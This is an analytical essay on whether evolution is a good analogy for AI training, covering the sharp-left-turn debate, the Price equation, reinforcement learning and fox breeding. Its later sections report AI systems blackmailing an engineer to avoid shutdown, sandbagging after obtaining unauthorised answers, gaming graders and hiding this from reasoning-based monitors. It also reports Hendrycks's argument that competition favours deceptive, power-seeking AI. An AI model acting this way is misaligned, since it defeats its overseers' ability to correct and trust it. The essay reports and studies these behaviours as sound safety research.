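2 × 631,000,000 ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation.

Selection makes one update in the same time. Even if culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what a brain learns, that is equivalent to 126,000 updates. Pope concludes that culture moves roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

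The share that culture keeps is a guess, but the conclusion survives large changes in it.

| Share of learning that culture keeps | Speed of culture relative to genes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 times |
| 1 in 100 million | 13 times |
| 1 in 1.26 billion | Equal |

A bigger weakness is that the calculation treats a brain update and a generation of selection as equally informative. Pope thinks the brain's update is probably better. But many brain updates record things like where someone left their shoes, which is no use to the next generation. The figure of 100,000 is therefore best read as an illustration of how large the gap could be.

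On this account, human brains had always done far more learning than selection did, and culture stopped most of it from going to waste. Brains didn't suddenly become much better at learning. Pope argues that AI development has no comparable store of wasted learning, because developers spend most of their computing power on a single large model rather than training billions of small learners, deleting each one and then slightly adjusting the code. In one experimental method that put one learning process inside another, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one. Later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computing.

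Pope says that to get a sharp left turn for the same reasons as in human evolution, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create an inner optimizer whose own training signal doesn't mention human values or objectives.
2. Give it roughly billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer has.
3. Let it run without any supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimizer.

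The inner optimizer here is the brain's learning process, not the adult mind it produces. Pope thinks no sensible developer would meet these conditions. He compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns. Its cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps, so other carmakers have nothing to learn from its accidents.

### Whether an explained case is still evidence

Mowshowitz replies that explaining an event doesn't stop it from being evidence. He argues that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and humans consciously pursued genetic fitness, people would surely take that as a reason to worry less about AI. What actually happened should therefore make them worry at least somewhat more.

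Soares thinks general features of optimization caused the human takeoff and will cause one in AI. Pope replies that the human case supports this only if the takeoff was less likely without those features, and he thinks the bottleneck alone made it nearly certain. He also says the slow history Mowshowitz imagines is close to impossible, and that if it had happened, he would have to rebuild his whole understanding of how optimizers gain abilities.

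Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that the general features exist, and believes they would have guaranteed a human takeoff. If the takeoff was just as certain without them, observing it should leave that confidence at 50%. If it was only half as likely without them, the confidence should rise to 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%. Pope's reasoning is correct if the bottleneck fully explains the takeoff. The less sure we are of that explanation, the more strongly the human takeoff supports the existence of the general features.

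Mowshowitz also criticizes the three conditions, arguing that a dangerous inner optimizer wouldn't have to be deliberate and might need only enough power to escape control, not billions of times more than the outer process. It also wouldn't have to be free of all supervision. Selection has always limited human culture to some extent, since communities that forbid having children have trouble growing, but this hasn't kept culture aligned with fitness.

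Pope replies that Mowshowitz misread the list, which covers only turns with the same causes as the human one. That answers the criticism, but a developer could still avoid all three conditions and train an AI that gains abilities quickly and pursues the wrong goals for some other reason.

### Whether anyone has explained the human takeoff

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit challenges the explanation that humans took off because they could pass on what they learned. Other animals do this too. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams that change the conditions their offspring live in. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which are active both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Kulveit takes these as a sign that monkey brains can copy behavior in bulk. He asks why only humans took off if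 passing on learning was so valuable and other animals already had the means.

Pope's own arithmetic makes the question harder, because if an animal's brain also made a billion updates in a generation and passed on just one in a million, its culture would still change about a thousand times faster than its genes. Pope answers that other species reached a limit on how much they could pass on, so learning from parents gave each generation a fixed advantage instead of a growing one.

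A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose each generation discovers 10 useful skills and passes on a fraction f of everything it knows. The number of skills will settle at

10/(1 − f).

If half of the skills survive, the total settles at 20. If 90% survive, it settles at 100, and if 99% survive, at 1,000. If nothing is lost, the total grows without limit. A species can therefore have culture for a million years without accumulating many skills, and a modest improvement in transmission can then greatly increase the total. In a comment on Kulveit's essay, Cannell describes a similar threshold, at which new knowledge begins to outweigh what is lost when individuals die. He thinks symbolic language allowed humans to cross it.

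This defends Pope's claim that losing less knowledge could cause a takeoff, but not his claim to know what caused the human one. Kulveit argues that language is more like new software than an increase in the amount of data people can transmit, and that it also lets many people coordinate and think together. He imagines a world in which repeating a certain string of 128 bits casts a spell that gives people a large advantage. Their ancestors could easily have transmitted the string, but would have gained nothing until somebody found it. If culture began with a discovery of that sort, AI systems might make sudden discoveries too.

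Kulveit's commenters disagree about when the takeoff began. One dates it to the origin of modern humans about 300,000 years ago, and another thinks the development of farming about 12,000 years ago is a better candidate. If the later date is right, the sharpest change came after people had already had modern brains and passed on skills for hundreds of thousands of years, so some other cause must also have mattered.

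Pope says he never set out to explain why humans in particular took off. He needs only the claim that wasted learning was a necessary part of the cause, because if AI has no such waste, it can't take off in the same way. That claim is easier to defend than a whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the takeoff would have been nearly certain without general causes, which his reply to Mowshowitz requires. Kulveit is also skeptical of strong conclusions from human evolution, including confident predictions of a sudden jump.

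### A designer in evolution's place

Byrnes still agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor match for AI training, but thinks the worry remains justified under a better comparison. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) replaces evolution with Ev, an imaginary designer who wants humans to have high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a learning algorithm and innate drives, such as a liking for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests the design in Africa 100,000 years ago, adjusts it until it works, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, hormonal birth control, and drugs that people take to suppress the hunger she gave them.

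In this story, Ev corresponds to the programmers, human learning to AI training, and adult humans to trained AIs that keep learning. This fits Pope's three levels. It also allows for modern humans being new learners, because Ev designed the rewards that every generation learned from, though she would still be surprised by what people came to want.

Byrnes attributes much of the surprise to changes that humans themselves made. Humans kept increasing their abilities by proposing ideas, testing them and building on the ones that worked, but nothing comparable corrected their goals toward Ev's. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable AI to create new options for itself in the same way, and its programmers to have trouble predicting what it will do with them.

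Pope had already objected to versions of the analogy that put programmers in evolution's place, because a programmer's choices and natural selection have very different causes. This objection doesn't fully answer Byrnes, because Ev makes choices as a programmer would, and the comparison depends mainly on what happens to learners after someone sets their rewards. Still, Ev is fictional and her surprise comes from the same human history, so the story reinterprets the old evidence without adding a second case. Byrnes also accepts that developers have tools Ev didn't use, such as better testing before release and supervision afterward.

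### How AI development looks in 2026

In 2023, Pope described training as mostly prediction, with "a little bit of RL [reinforcement learning] on top". The leading laboratories now use much more reinforcement learning. A model may write many thousands of words of reasoning before it receives a reward, so each attempt looks a little like a lifetime followed by one step of selection.

These runs still don't meet Pope's conditions. Each new attempt begins with weights that earlier attempts have improved, so the learning isn't lost. The model usually starts from a network trained on human writing, which contains a lot about what people value. Trainers can also reward or penalize the reasoning itself, as long as they can read it, whereas natural selection could not act directly on thoughts. Even a million steps of reasoning between updates would be a thousandth of Pope's billion. But large reinforcement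 learning runs do give reward more influence over a model's goals, which brings AI closer to the human learning that Pope prefers as a comparison.

Byrnes's 2021 argument has aged less well in one respect. Byrnes thought developers would probably not build a model that starts out with broad knowledge and can keep extending it without further training, because the more a model already knows, the less it gains during training from being able to learn. Byrnes called this the weakest part of the argument and accepted that the evolution analogy might be sound if such a model appeared. Today's models can work for hours on programming or mathematical research, usually with fixed weights. They don't yet learn without limit, but they come much closer than GPT-3, the language model Byrnes discussed.

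AI models also lose much of what they work out. Kulveit suggested teaching GPT-4, a later model, something new and then checking whether it still knew it in a new conversation. Some products now save notes between conversations, but the weights normally stay the same. This loss resembles the waste that Pope says AI development lacks. A better way to keep what models learn in use could therefore increase their abilities quickly. The increase might be small, though, since what a model learns in one conversation may be much less useful than what it learns in training.

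Developers already pass on some of a model's work by training new models on its outputs. Pope recognized in 2023 that this resembles culture more closely than other kinds of AI progress do, and he considered it riskier because repeated rounds could move a model away from human values. In its simplest form, a model produces many answers, a test selects the good ones, and a new model trains on those. Pope expected this to go furthest in areas such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. In most other areas, he expected the test scores to become less and less reliable measures of real quality.

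Pope also thought progress could speed up sharply once AI did more AI research than people did. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories.

Pope doesn't expect such research to undermine alignment. He listed eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in AI's abilities, and expected no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 possible pairs. He had not tested the pairs but proposed that researchers do so. Mowshowitz objects that compatibility among systems of similar ability is weak evidence about much more capable systems, where he expects the methods to fail. Testing the same methods on successively more capable models would provide better evidence on this than human evolution does.

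## How gradient descent and natural selection compare step by step

Critics also object to the fourth step because the two processes change their products in different ways. In natural selection, variants arise and the ones that reproduce most become more common. Gradient descent calculates how to improve a network and edits its weights directly. The comparison can still hold, but only if training shares the features of selection that caused human goals to diverge from fitness.

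### One step of each process

Mutations arise in genomes at random, whether or not they help. In each generation, natural selection only changes how many copies of each version exist.

One step of gradient descent edits a single network. An algorithm called backpropagation works backward from the errors in the network's outputs to calculate how to change each weight.

Reinforcement learning falls between the two. For example, a language model may write eight answers to a question, and a program scores them. Trying answers is the only way to find out which ones earn a high reward, but backpropagation then calculates how to change the weights to make those answers more likely.

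| | Natural selection | Gradient descent on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genomes in a population | Nothing has to vary | Answers from one model |
| What gets a score | A whole life | Each output | Usually a whole attempt |
| What changes | How common each gene is | The weights | The weights |
| How the process finds improvements | Trial | Calculation | Trial, then calculation |
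| How often it updates | Once a generation | After each batch of examples | After each batch of attempts |

Pope's objection concerned what changes, and an online post titled *natural selection vs gradient descent* makes the same point.

Feedback also comes much faster in AI training. The AI company Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks of reinforcement learning, or about 40 a second, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A human generation of 20 years is about 260 times as long as that training run. Natural selection tests many lives at once, but it takes a generation to build on the results.

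### Which differences could prevent drift

A short genome limits how much information natural selection can pass on. Gradient descent avoids this limit because it edits the same weights that store what the model learns. A complicated goal is therefore more likely to end up in a trained network than in a genome, though training may still produce a simpler goal that earns the same score.

Selection also needs variation. As Pope pointed out, it could not favor people who valued genetic fitness as such, because no ancestor did. Gradient descent on examples does not have this limit, since it can calculate a change that is not present in any existing network.

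Reinforcement learning is more like selection in this respect, because a reward can't directly strengthen an answer that the model never gives. Reflection's engineers faced this problem when they wanted their model, Beam, to admit when it didn't know something, which the starting model rarely did. They first trained it on examples, two-thirds of which showed it declining to answer, and only then used rewards to teach it when to decline.

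Frequent feedback partly removes another cause of drift. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, people needed a taste for certain foods because births were too rare for them to learn from births which foods helped. A language model gets an error signal for every word in its first stage of training, so it has less need for substitutes like these tastes. But frequent feedback doesn't help with results that take years to appear, such as whether a piece of advice was good. Nor does it help after training ends, when the model meets new situations and its weights no longer change.

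Like selection, reinforcement learning can also favor traits that don't contribute to success, a weakness that training on examples largely avoids. Selection depends on how many descendants an organism leaves overall, so a useless gene can spread if it happens to occur in successful organisms. Similarly, if a whole attempt gets a single reward, the usual methods make every word of a successful attempt more likely, including words that contributed nothing. Accidental associations tend to cancel out over many attempts, but a habit that regularly accompanies success can spread without contributing to it.

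Selection and gradient descent both act on what a system does, not on why it does it. This is the cause of drift that matters most for the argument from evolution, and it remains in every kind of training. An agent that wants light behaves the same in training as one that wants to press the button that turns on the lamp. Calculating the direction of improvement doesn't solve this. If a network's outputs are already perfect, the gradient is zero whatever the network's goal. If they aren't, two networks with identical outputs may still receive different changes, because their weights produce those outputs in different ways. But the loss contains no term for motive, so nothing ensures that these changes lead to the intended motive.

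The essay *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the same point about AI. It adds that looking only at what training selects leaves out how an AI might change its motives by reflecting on them.

However, varied training may favor some motives over others. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare behaviors that happen to earn reward with reasoning about how to earn it. In the model, more varied training makes this reasoning more likely to dominate by the end, even if it was rare at the start. This is plausibly because a particular habit helps only in some tasks, while working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. An AI that reasons this way would pursue the training objective, which would close the inner gap but not the outer one.

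### Following a gradient by trial

Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. On this view, backpropagation is a far more efficient way to calculate the update that natural selection makes by trial. Real evolution meets such assumptions only roughly, since genes come in discrete versions and some mutations are much more likely than others.

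Evolution strategies, a family of training methods, put the idea into practice. As *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains, they approximate a gradient from random changes to the weights, with no need for backpropagation. The programmer makes N copies of a network with weights θ and adds different random noise, εᵢ, to each copy, scaled to a chosen size. The program tests every copy and converts its reward to a score Zᵢ, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The update is

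θ_new = θ_old + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where α is the step size. Copies whose noise took them uphill, toward higher reward, tend to score above average, so their noise counts positively. Copies that went downhill count negatively. Movement in all other directions tends to cancel.

It cancels only partly if there are few copies. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate that if reward rises at a constant rate in one direction, the network moves uphill by α on average and sideways by about

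α√((d − 1)/N),

where d is the number of weights. With seven billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times the useful movement. Backpropagation calculates the direction without any of this noise, apart from what comes from the choice of examples.

Yet 30 copies can be enough to train language models with billions of weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used that many on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. One model, Qwen-2.5-7B, improved from 31.2% to 66.8% accuracy, while the best of three reinforcement learning setups brought it to 55.1%. In the simple case that Dailey and colleagues analyze, sideways movement doesn't affect the reward, which helps explain why such a rough estimate can work. These models had already learned from large amounts of text. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*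 (2025) reports that training a model from scratch requires large populations.

Dailey and colleagues found a difference between evolution strategies and evolution when they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 800 small Sudoku puzzles for 500 steps, with 30 randomly changed copies at each step. Early on, many copies did better than the original. Partway through, the share that did better fell to about zero, but the original kept improving. Random changes of this size damaged the network, but some damaged it less than others, and the average of the changes, weighted by score, still improved it.

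Selection among organisms that reproduce by copying themselves can't make progress if every mutant does worse than its parent, because the parent's type stays common. Evolution strategies can still improve in that case because they use an averaging step that this kind of selection lacks. They discard all the copies and move the original to a point that no copy occupied. When the researchers instead moved the original toward only the best of the 30 copies, it improved less.

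Another result from Qiu and colleagues complicates the argument from evolution. When they trained models to give concise answers, reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless they added a penalty, while evolution strategies kept the models' behavior reasonable without one. They attribute this to evolution strategies rewarding a whole neighborhood of similar networks, which is harder to exploit than a reward for a single network. If this holds for other tasks, a method that looks more like evolution might cause less drift than standard reinforcement learning.

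### The Price equation

The Price equation describes natural selection and AI training in the same terms. Suppose a population contains several types, and type i has a share qᵢ and a trait value zᵢ. In one step, its share is multiplied by wᵢ, its reproductive weight, scaled so that the average weight is 1. The trait value may also change by Δzᵢ. The new average of the trait is Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ), so the change in the average is

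Δz̄ = [Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ] + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since the average weight is 1, the part in brackets is the covariance of weight and trait. This gives the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz),

where E means the average over the original population. The covariance is the effect of selection, and the last term, called transmission, covers changes in the trait itself as it passes to the next generation.

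For a language model, the population is all the answers it might give, and an answer's share is its probability. Suppose that 40% of answers show some trait and that an update multiplies their probability by 1.2. The other 60% must then have a weight of about 0.867 to keep the average at 1. Scoring the trait as 1 if present and 0 if absent, the covariance is

0.4 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.08,

so the trait rises from 40% to 48%. Transmission is zero, because an answer that shows the trait still shows it whichever version of the model produced it. Animals can differ from their parents. If one in ten offspring of carriers lost the trait, transmission would be 0.4 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.048, and the trait would rise only to 43.2%.

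### A habit that spread without a direct reward

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the equation to small language models. A trait "hitchhikes" when it isn't part of the reward but becomes more or less common as training changes the probabilities of answers. A familiar example from breeding is floppy ears in foxes bred for tameness.

In one experiment, a model with half a billion weights answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a hint, such as a remark that the user had guessed B. The model was rewarded only for the correct answer, whether or not that answer matched the hint. The researchers varied how often the training hints were right, from 10% to 90%, and trained some models without hints. They ran each condition three times, with 100 updates per run.

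They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. They measured the hints' influence by comparing how often a model chose a particular wrong option when the hint named it and when the hint named a different wrong option. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Hints had almost no effect on models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints.

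With four options, copying a hint that is right 25% of the time earns no more reward than guessing, but copying one that is right half the time earns twice as much. Copying hints therefore helped the models earn reward in training, rather than merely accompanying something else that did. It is a proxy much like redness in the maze example, except that redness never failed in training, whereas copying became dominant even when it gave the wrong answer half the time. Doing the arithmetic would have earned more reward, but copying was probably easier to learn.

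In a second experiment, the researchers measured the internal activity of a model with two billion weights as it learned to solve school mathematics problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features. From 32,768 features, they chose five associated with correct answers before training, five with wrong answers and five with neither. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, so a given answer always produced the same feature activity and transmission was zero.

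Over 20 updates, features associated with correct answers generally became more active and those associated with wrong answers less active. Most of this change happened within about five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving. The changes calculated from the Price equation correlated at 0.98 with the changes measured in fresh answers. The slope was 1.02, where 1 would mean that the calculated changes were the right size on average.

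### What a good fit can show

The Price equation follows from the definitions of an average and a covariance, so it holds for any process that changes the shares of different types in a population. A library that buys more copies of some books and throws others away changes its average page count exactly as the equation requires. These figures are therefore not strong evidence that AI training works like evolution. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) describes the equation's two terms as "an accounting correspondence" rather than a law of how things change.

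Soubki and colleagues needed the model from after each update to calculate the weights in their equation. A random update would also have satisfied the equation, so the correlation of 0.98 mainly shows that they sampled enough answers to estimate both sides accurately. They acknowledge that the method accounts for changes but doesn't forecast them. The spread of hint-following is an empirical finding, because the equation doesn't guarantee that copying hints will correlate with reward.

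The same objection applies to broader attempts to unify the two processes. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a formula that covers natural selection, gradient descent and many other methods:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here θ stands for traits or weights, and f is how steeply performance rises with each of them. The metric M determines how far a given slope moves them. The term b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. Frank describes the formula as a mathematical structure, "not an empirical hypothesis".

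Natural selection and gradient descent can fit the same formula even when one can reach a result that the other can't, because M differs between them. For natural selection, M comes from the variation in the population, while for plain gradient descent it is just the step size. Suppose that performance rises with each of two traits at a slope of 0.5, but organisms vary in only one of them, with a variance of 0.04. Selection changes that trait by 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 and leaves the other unchanged. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.04 changes both by 0.02.

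### Forecasts that could have failed

Frank distinguishes between describing a change after it has happened and predicting what comes next from the present state and a rule. Reflection predicted in this way, which makes its results better evidence than a good fit to the Price equation.

Its engineers used a version of the replicator equation, a standard model of selection in which types with an advantage become more common. Let π be the share of a model's attempts that show some behavior, and let L be the log-odds of that behavior, ln(π/(1 − π)). Then

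dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π).

Here g is how much better the behavior scores than the alternatives on the same task, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for how fast the model learns. A behavior becomes more common if its g is positive, becomes rarer if it is negative, and stays about as common if it is near zero. The engineers measured π and g before training, from a few dozen groups of scored attempts. They estimated κη from one completed run and reused it for the others.

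Reflection's equation differs from ordinary selection in one way, the extra factor π(1 − π). This factor is 0.25 for a behavior in half of all attempts and about 0.01 for one in 1% of them, so with the same advantage, the rarer behavior's log-odds rise about 25 times more slowly. Among the moths with a fitness of 3 or 4, by contrast, the log-odds of being dark rise by ln(4/3) every generation, however rare dark moths are. According to *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, other reinforcement learning rules do take the replicator form.

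Reflection tested two kinds of forecast. The first predicted how much reward a model would gain, using a related equation in which reward rises faster when the model's scores vary more across attempts at the same task. Across 318 training runs, the correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. A simpler forecast, based only on the best reward the starting model could reach in a fixed number of tries, had a correlation of 0.46.

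The second kind of forecast used the replicator equation and measurements made before training to predict whether a given misbehavior would spread or die out under different reward functions. The engineers used these predictions to change rewards and filter data so that faults such as unnecessary formatting became rarer.

Unlike the Price equation, these forecasts could have been wrong. They support the idea that whether reinforcement learning spreads a behavior depends largely on how common it is at the start and how much better it scores than the alternatives. Natural selection works in much the same way. But the evidence comes from one company's own runs, and the faults it covers are minor.

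The forecasts are also about behavior in training, whereas the argument from evolution is about new situations. Reflection saw a small example of the difference. After training on some tasks that required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, a model began to ask unnecessary questions in other conversations. The engineers noticed and reduced this with a penalty. A forecast of how often the model asks questions in the original tasks wouldn't by itself have shown that the habit would appear elsewhere.

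None of these results shows that a model has goals. Soubki and colleagues also trained a plain table of probabilities for 512 questions with 16 possible answers each. They gave each answer a hidden quality, which determined its chance of a reward, and a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones. The table ran no search, so it was not a mesa-optimizer, yet its traits hitchhiked just as the equation required. The spread of hint-copying in a real model is equally compatible with a wish to please users, a belief that hints are good evidence, or no aim at all.

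## Whether people stand to AI as evolution stood to people

In the second link of the chain, from human intentions to the goals of trained AI, people choose what gradient descent optimizes for. Nobody had that role in natural selection. People can therefore avoid some mistakes that selection could not, but they can also choose the wrong objective.

### Three levels or four

Under Hubinger and colleagues' definitions, an AI's base optimizer is gradient descent, not humanity. They generally treat a base optimizer as a simple algorithm rather than an intelligent agent that chooses to create another one, though they say some of their reasoning would also apply to such an agent. People act one step earlier, by writing the training objective.

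Suppose a company wants a model that writes working programs. Nobody can check a program on every input, so the engineers reward the model whenever its program passes a set of tests. But a program can also pass by recognizing the tests and returning the expected answers. The outer gap is the difference between writing working programs and passing the tests. After training, the model may be trying to pass tests, to write code that looks professional or to please whoever reads it, since all three may have earned about the same reward. The inner gap is any difference between passing the tests and what the model pursues.

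Better tests would narrow the outer gap but wouldn't by themselves determine what the model pursues. Hubinger and colleagues mention that preventing the model from becoming an optimizer at all is also a way to deal with the inner gap. A model that runs no search has no mesa-objective that could be wrong, although its learned behavior could still fail in new situations.

Natural selection had no outer gap in this sense, because nobody intended anything by it. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest hasn't cheated natural selection, because it has more offspring and selection responds only to that. But a model that fakes its tests has cheated the company, because the company rewarded something other than what it wanted.

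The human case can also be described as having two gaps. Byrnes imagines a designer, Ev, who wants fitness but installs a liking for sugar, which is an outer gap. The values people learn may then depart from that reward, which is an inner gap. But this description works only because Ev has intentions, which evolution lacks. Real reward circuits were also tested over a long period, since those that led to few descendants disappeared, whereas a company's reward function may be a few months old.

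The chain could be counted as having four levels: natural selection, people, gradient descent and the trained model. All four are optimizers, at least loosely, if the model runs a search. Gradient descent fits the 2019 definition better than natural selection does, because it works from an explicit loss function.

However, gradient descent relates to people differently from how people relate to natural selection. People built gradient descent to optimize, whereas a mesa-optimizer arises because search happens to help with some other task. Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, meta-optimizer, for a system whose task is to produce a good base optimizer, such as a learning system that tunes gradient descent. Engineers who choose the loss function and the step size do much the same job. An engineer is therefore a mesa-optimizer relative to natural selection and something like a meta-optimizer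 relative to the model.

Gradient descent adds no goal of its own. It reduces whatever loss people give it, so it matters how many times the objective can change. It can change between fitness and human goals, between human goals and the training objective, and between the training objective and the model's goals. The usual three-level description is accurate as history, but it merges the last two gaps, the outer and the inner.

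We could divide the process more finely. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses the document in training. The company's intentions may differ from the document, and the document may differ from what the training rewards. "People" are also not a single party, since a company's leaders and its users may want different things. The exact number of levels matters less than which gap a given failure comes from, because a better objective can't be relied on to fix an inner gap.

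### What people can do that selection can't

Engineers can at least ask what a model might do with access to a bank account before they grant it, whereas natural selection can't eliminate a trait for harm it will only cause a hundred generations later. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich point out that aircraft designers use trial and error but also understand aerodynamics, so they can predict the effect of many changes. Engineers understand neural networks much less well. Boudry and Friederich compare AI engineers to breeders before modern genetics, who knew that traits ran in families but not how, and whose potatoes sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

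Developers can also fail to foresee how their models will be used. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the training meant to make them harmless consisted of chats without software tools. This had worked while people mainly chatted with the models. But when researchers tested the models as agents in fictional companies, where they could read and send email, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame the lack of harmlessness training with tools. Anthropic had prepared the models for the way people used earlier ones, which is close to the mistake that people attribute to evolution.

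People can also choose the objective and the data. They can write down what they want and show a model examples of it, which selection can't do for an organism. But a training objective has to be something that a rater or a program can score, and the scores may not match what people intended. In its ordinary training, Anthropic used a preference model, a network that scores answers in place of human raters. When Kutasov and colleagues used it to pick out good examples of how to behave in ethical dilemmas, the results were worse than when another language model simply removed the examples of bad behavior. They think the preference model was poor at recognizing good behavior in those situations.

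Developers can test a model before release, whereas selection tests organisms only by letting them live. But a capable model may recognize a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model, asked to choose between its users and its grader, reasons that it should choose the users because graders will reward that. The paper also cites Anthropic's account of a Claude model that obtained answers it wasn't authorized to see, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

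Nobody can deceive natural selection, since it has no beliefs about the organisms it acts on. Developers act on their beliefs about their models, which lets them plan but also means that a model can gain by appearing better than it is.

Looking inside the model would help with this, and developers can do so to some extent. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In tests designed by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of OpenAI's o3 mentioned their grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed some of those actions.

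Researchers can also measure a network's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite a measurement of Claude Opus 4.8 that found signs the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers weakened the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its reward fell. These results are evidence about what drives a model's behavior, and natural selection could not be guided by evidence of this kind. But a monitor detects only what researchers have trained it to detect, and a model can be aware of a grader without wanting to please it.

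Finally, developers can retrain a model that behaves badly. Højmark and colleagues warn that retraining may only teach the model what graders want in one more kind of situation. They mention earlier work in which alignment training carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Retraining also requires somebody to notice the fault and still control the model. Both are likely with a clumsy chatbot, but less likely with a system that hides its faults and runs in many places at once.

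### Breeding for tameness

Selective breeding falls between natural selection and AI training. A breeder has intentions and chooses which animals reproduce, but can't edit their brains.

The best-known experiment began in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed tame silver foxes in Novosibirsk, Siberia. Lyudmila Trut, who took over after Belyaev died, described the work in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The researchers started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. They tested each pup monthly from the age of one month by offering it food and trying to stroke it, then graded it at seven or eight months. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class let people pet them but showed no friendliness, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined. No more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females went on to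 breed. The researchers didn't train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any change would come from breeding.

By the sixth generation, some pups were so eager for human contact that the researchers added a higher class, the "elite". The elite made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70–80% after 30 to 35 generations. The foxes' resting levels of stress hormones also fell, and after 12 generations they were slightly more than half those of ordinary farm foxes.

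Some foxes also developed floppy ears and white patches, which nobody had selected for, much as unrewarded traits can spread in AI training. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020) doubt that these changes were new, because the foxes descended from Canadian farm stock in which white patches already occurred. Their criticism is mainly about these side effects and does not undermine the finding that the foxes became tamer.

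The researchers selected on behavior alone, and as far as anyone can tell they got foxes that like people rather than merely tolerate them. This result counts against the idea that selecting minds for a trait usually produces minds that want something unrelated. But the researchers tested the foxes in much the same conditions they lived in, and never gave them new powers. Foxes also can't work out why someone is testing them, so one that wags its tail is probably friendly. A model that gives friendly answers might instead have learned that such answers score well.

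Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, mainly because people can deliberately shape the training. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, he writes that if someone had bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, they would plausibly have those traits across the whole range of things humans now do. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding program carefully, he thinks it might not break down until abilities were far beyond today's.

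This thought experiment exposes a weakness in the argument from evolution, though it adds no evidence to that from the foxes. The argument uses the one case where nobody was trying to produce a particular kind of mind. The thought experiment also shows that Christiano's optimism depends on the breeding continuing as abilities grow, and on the breeders being able to tell friendly humans from humans who act friendly in order to breed.

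Darwin noticed a similar limit. Boudry and Friederich quote *On the Origin of Species*: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Nature, Darwin continued, can act on every internal organ. An animal that looks healthy but has a weak heart may win a prize at a show, but it won't live long in the wild. Developers who select AI systems for good answers face the same limit as the breeder unless they can check the answers against something the model can't fake.

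### Competition among AI systems

Developers may not remain the ones who select AI systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that companies and armies will compete by using AI, and that their competition will be a form of natural selection that acts on AI systems directly, whatever their makers intend. This differs from the argument from evolution, which infers what training will do from what happened to humans.

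Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems already meet all three, because companies build different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy the designs that sell. Hendrycks adds that a new generation of AI could take minutes instead of decades.

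In one of Hendrycks's examples, a company tells its AI not to break the law, while a competitor tells its AI only not to get caught. The competitor's AI has all the first one's options and more, so it will tend to make more money. Hendrycks expects such systems to spread, along with systems that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. He calls these traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to.

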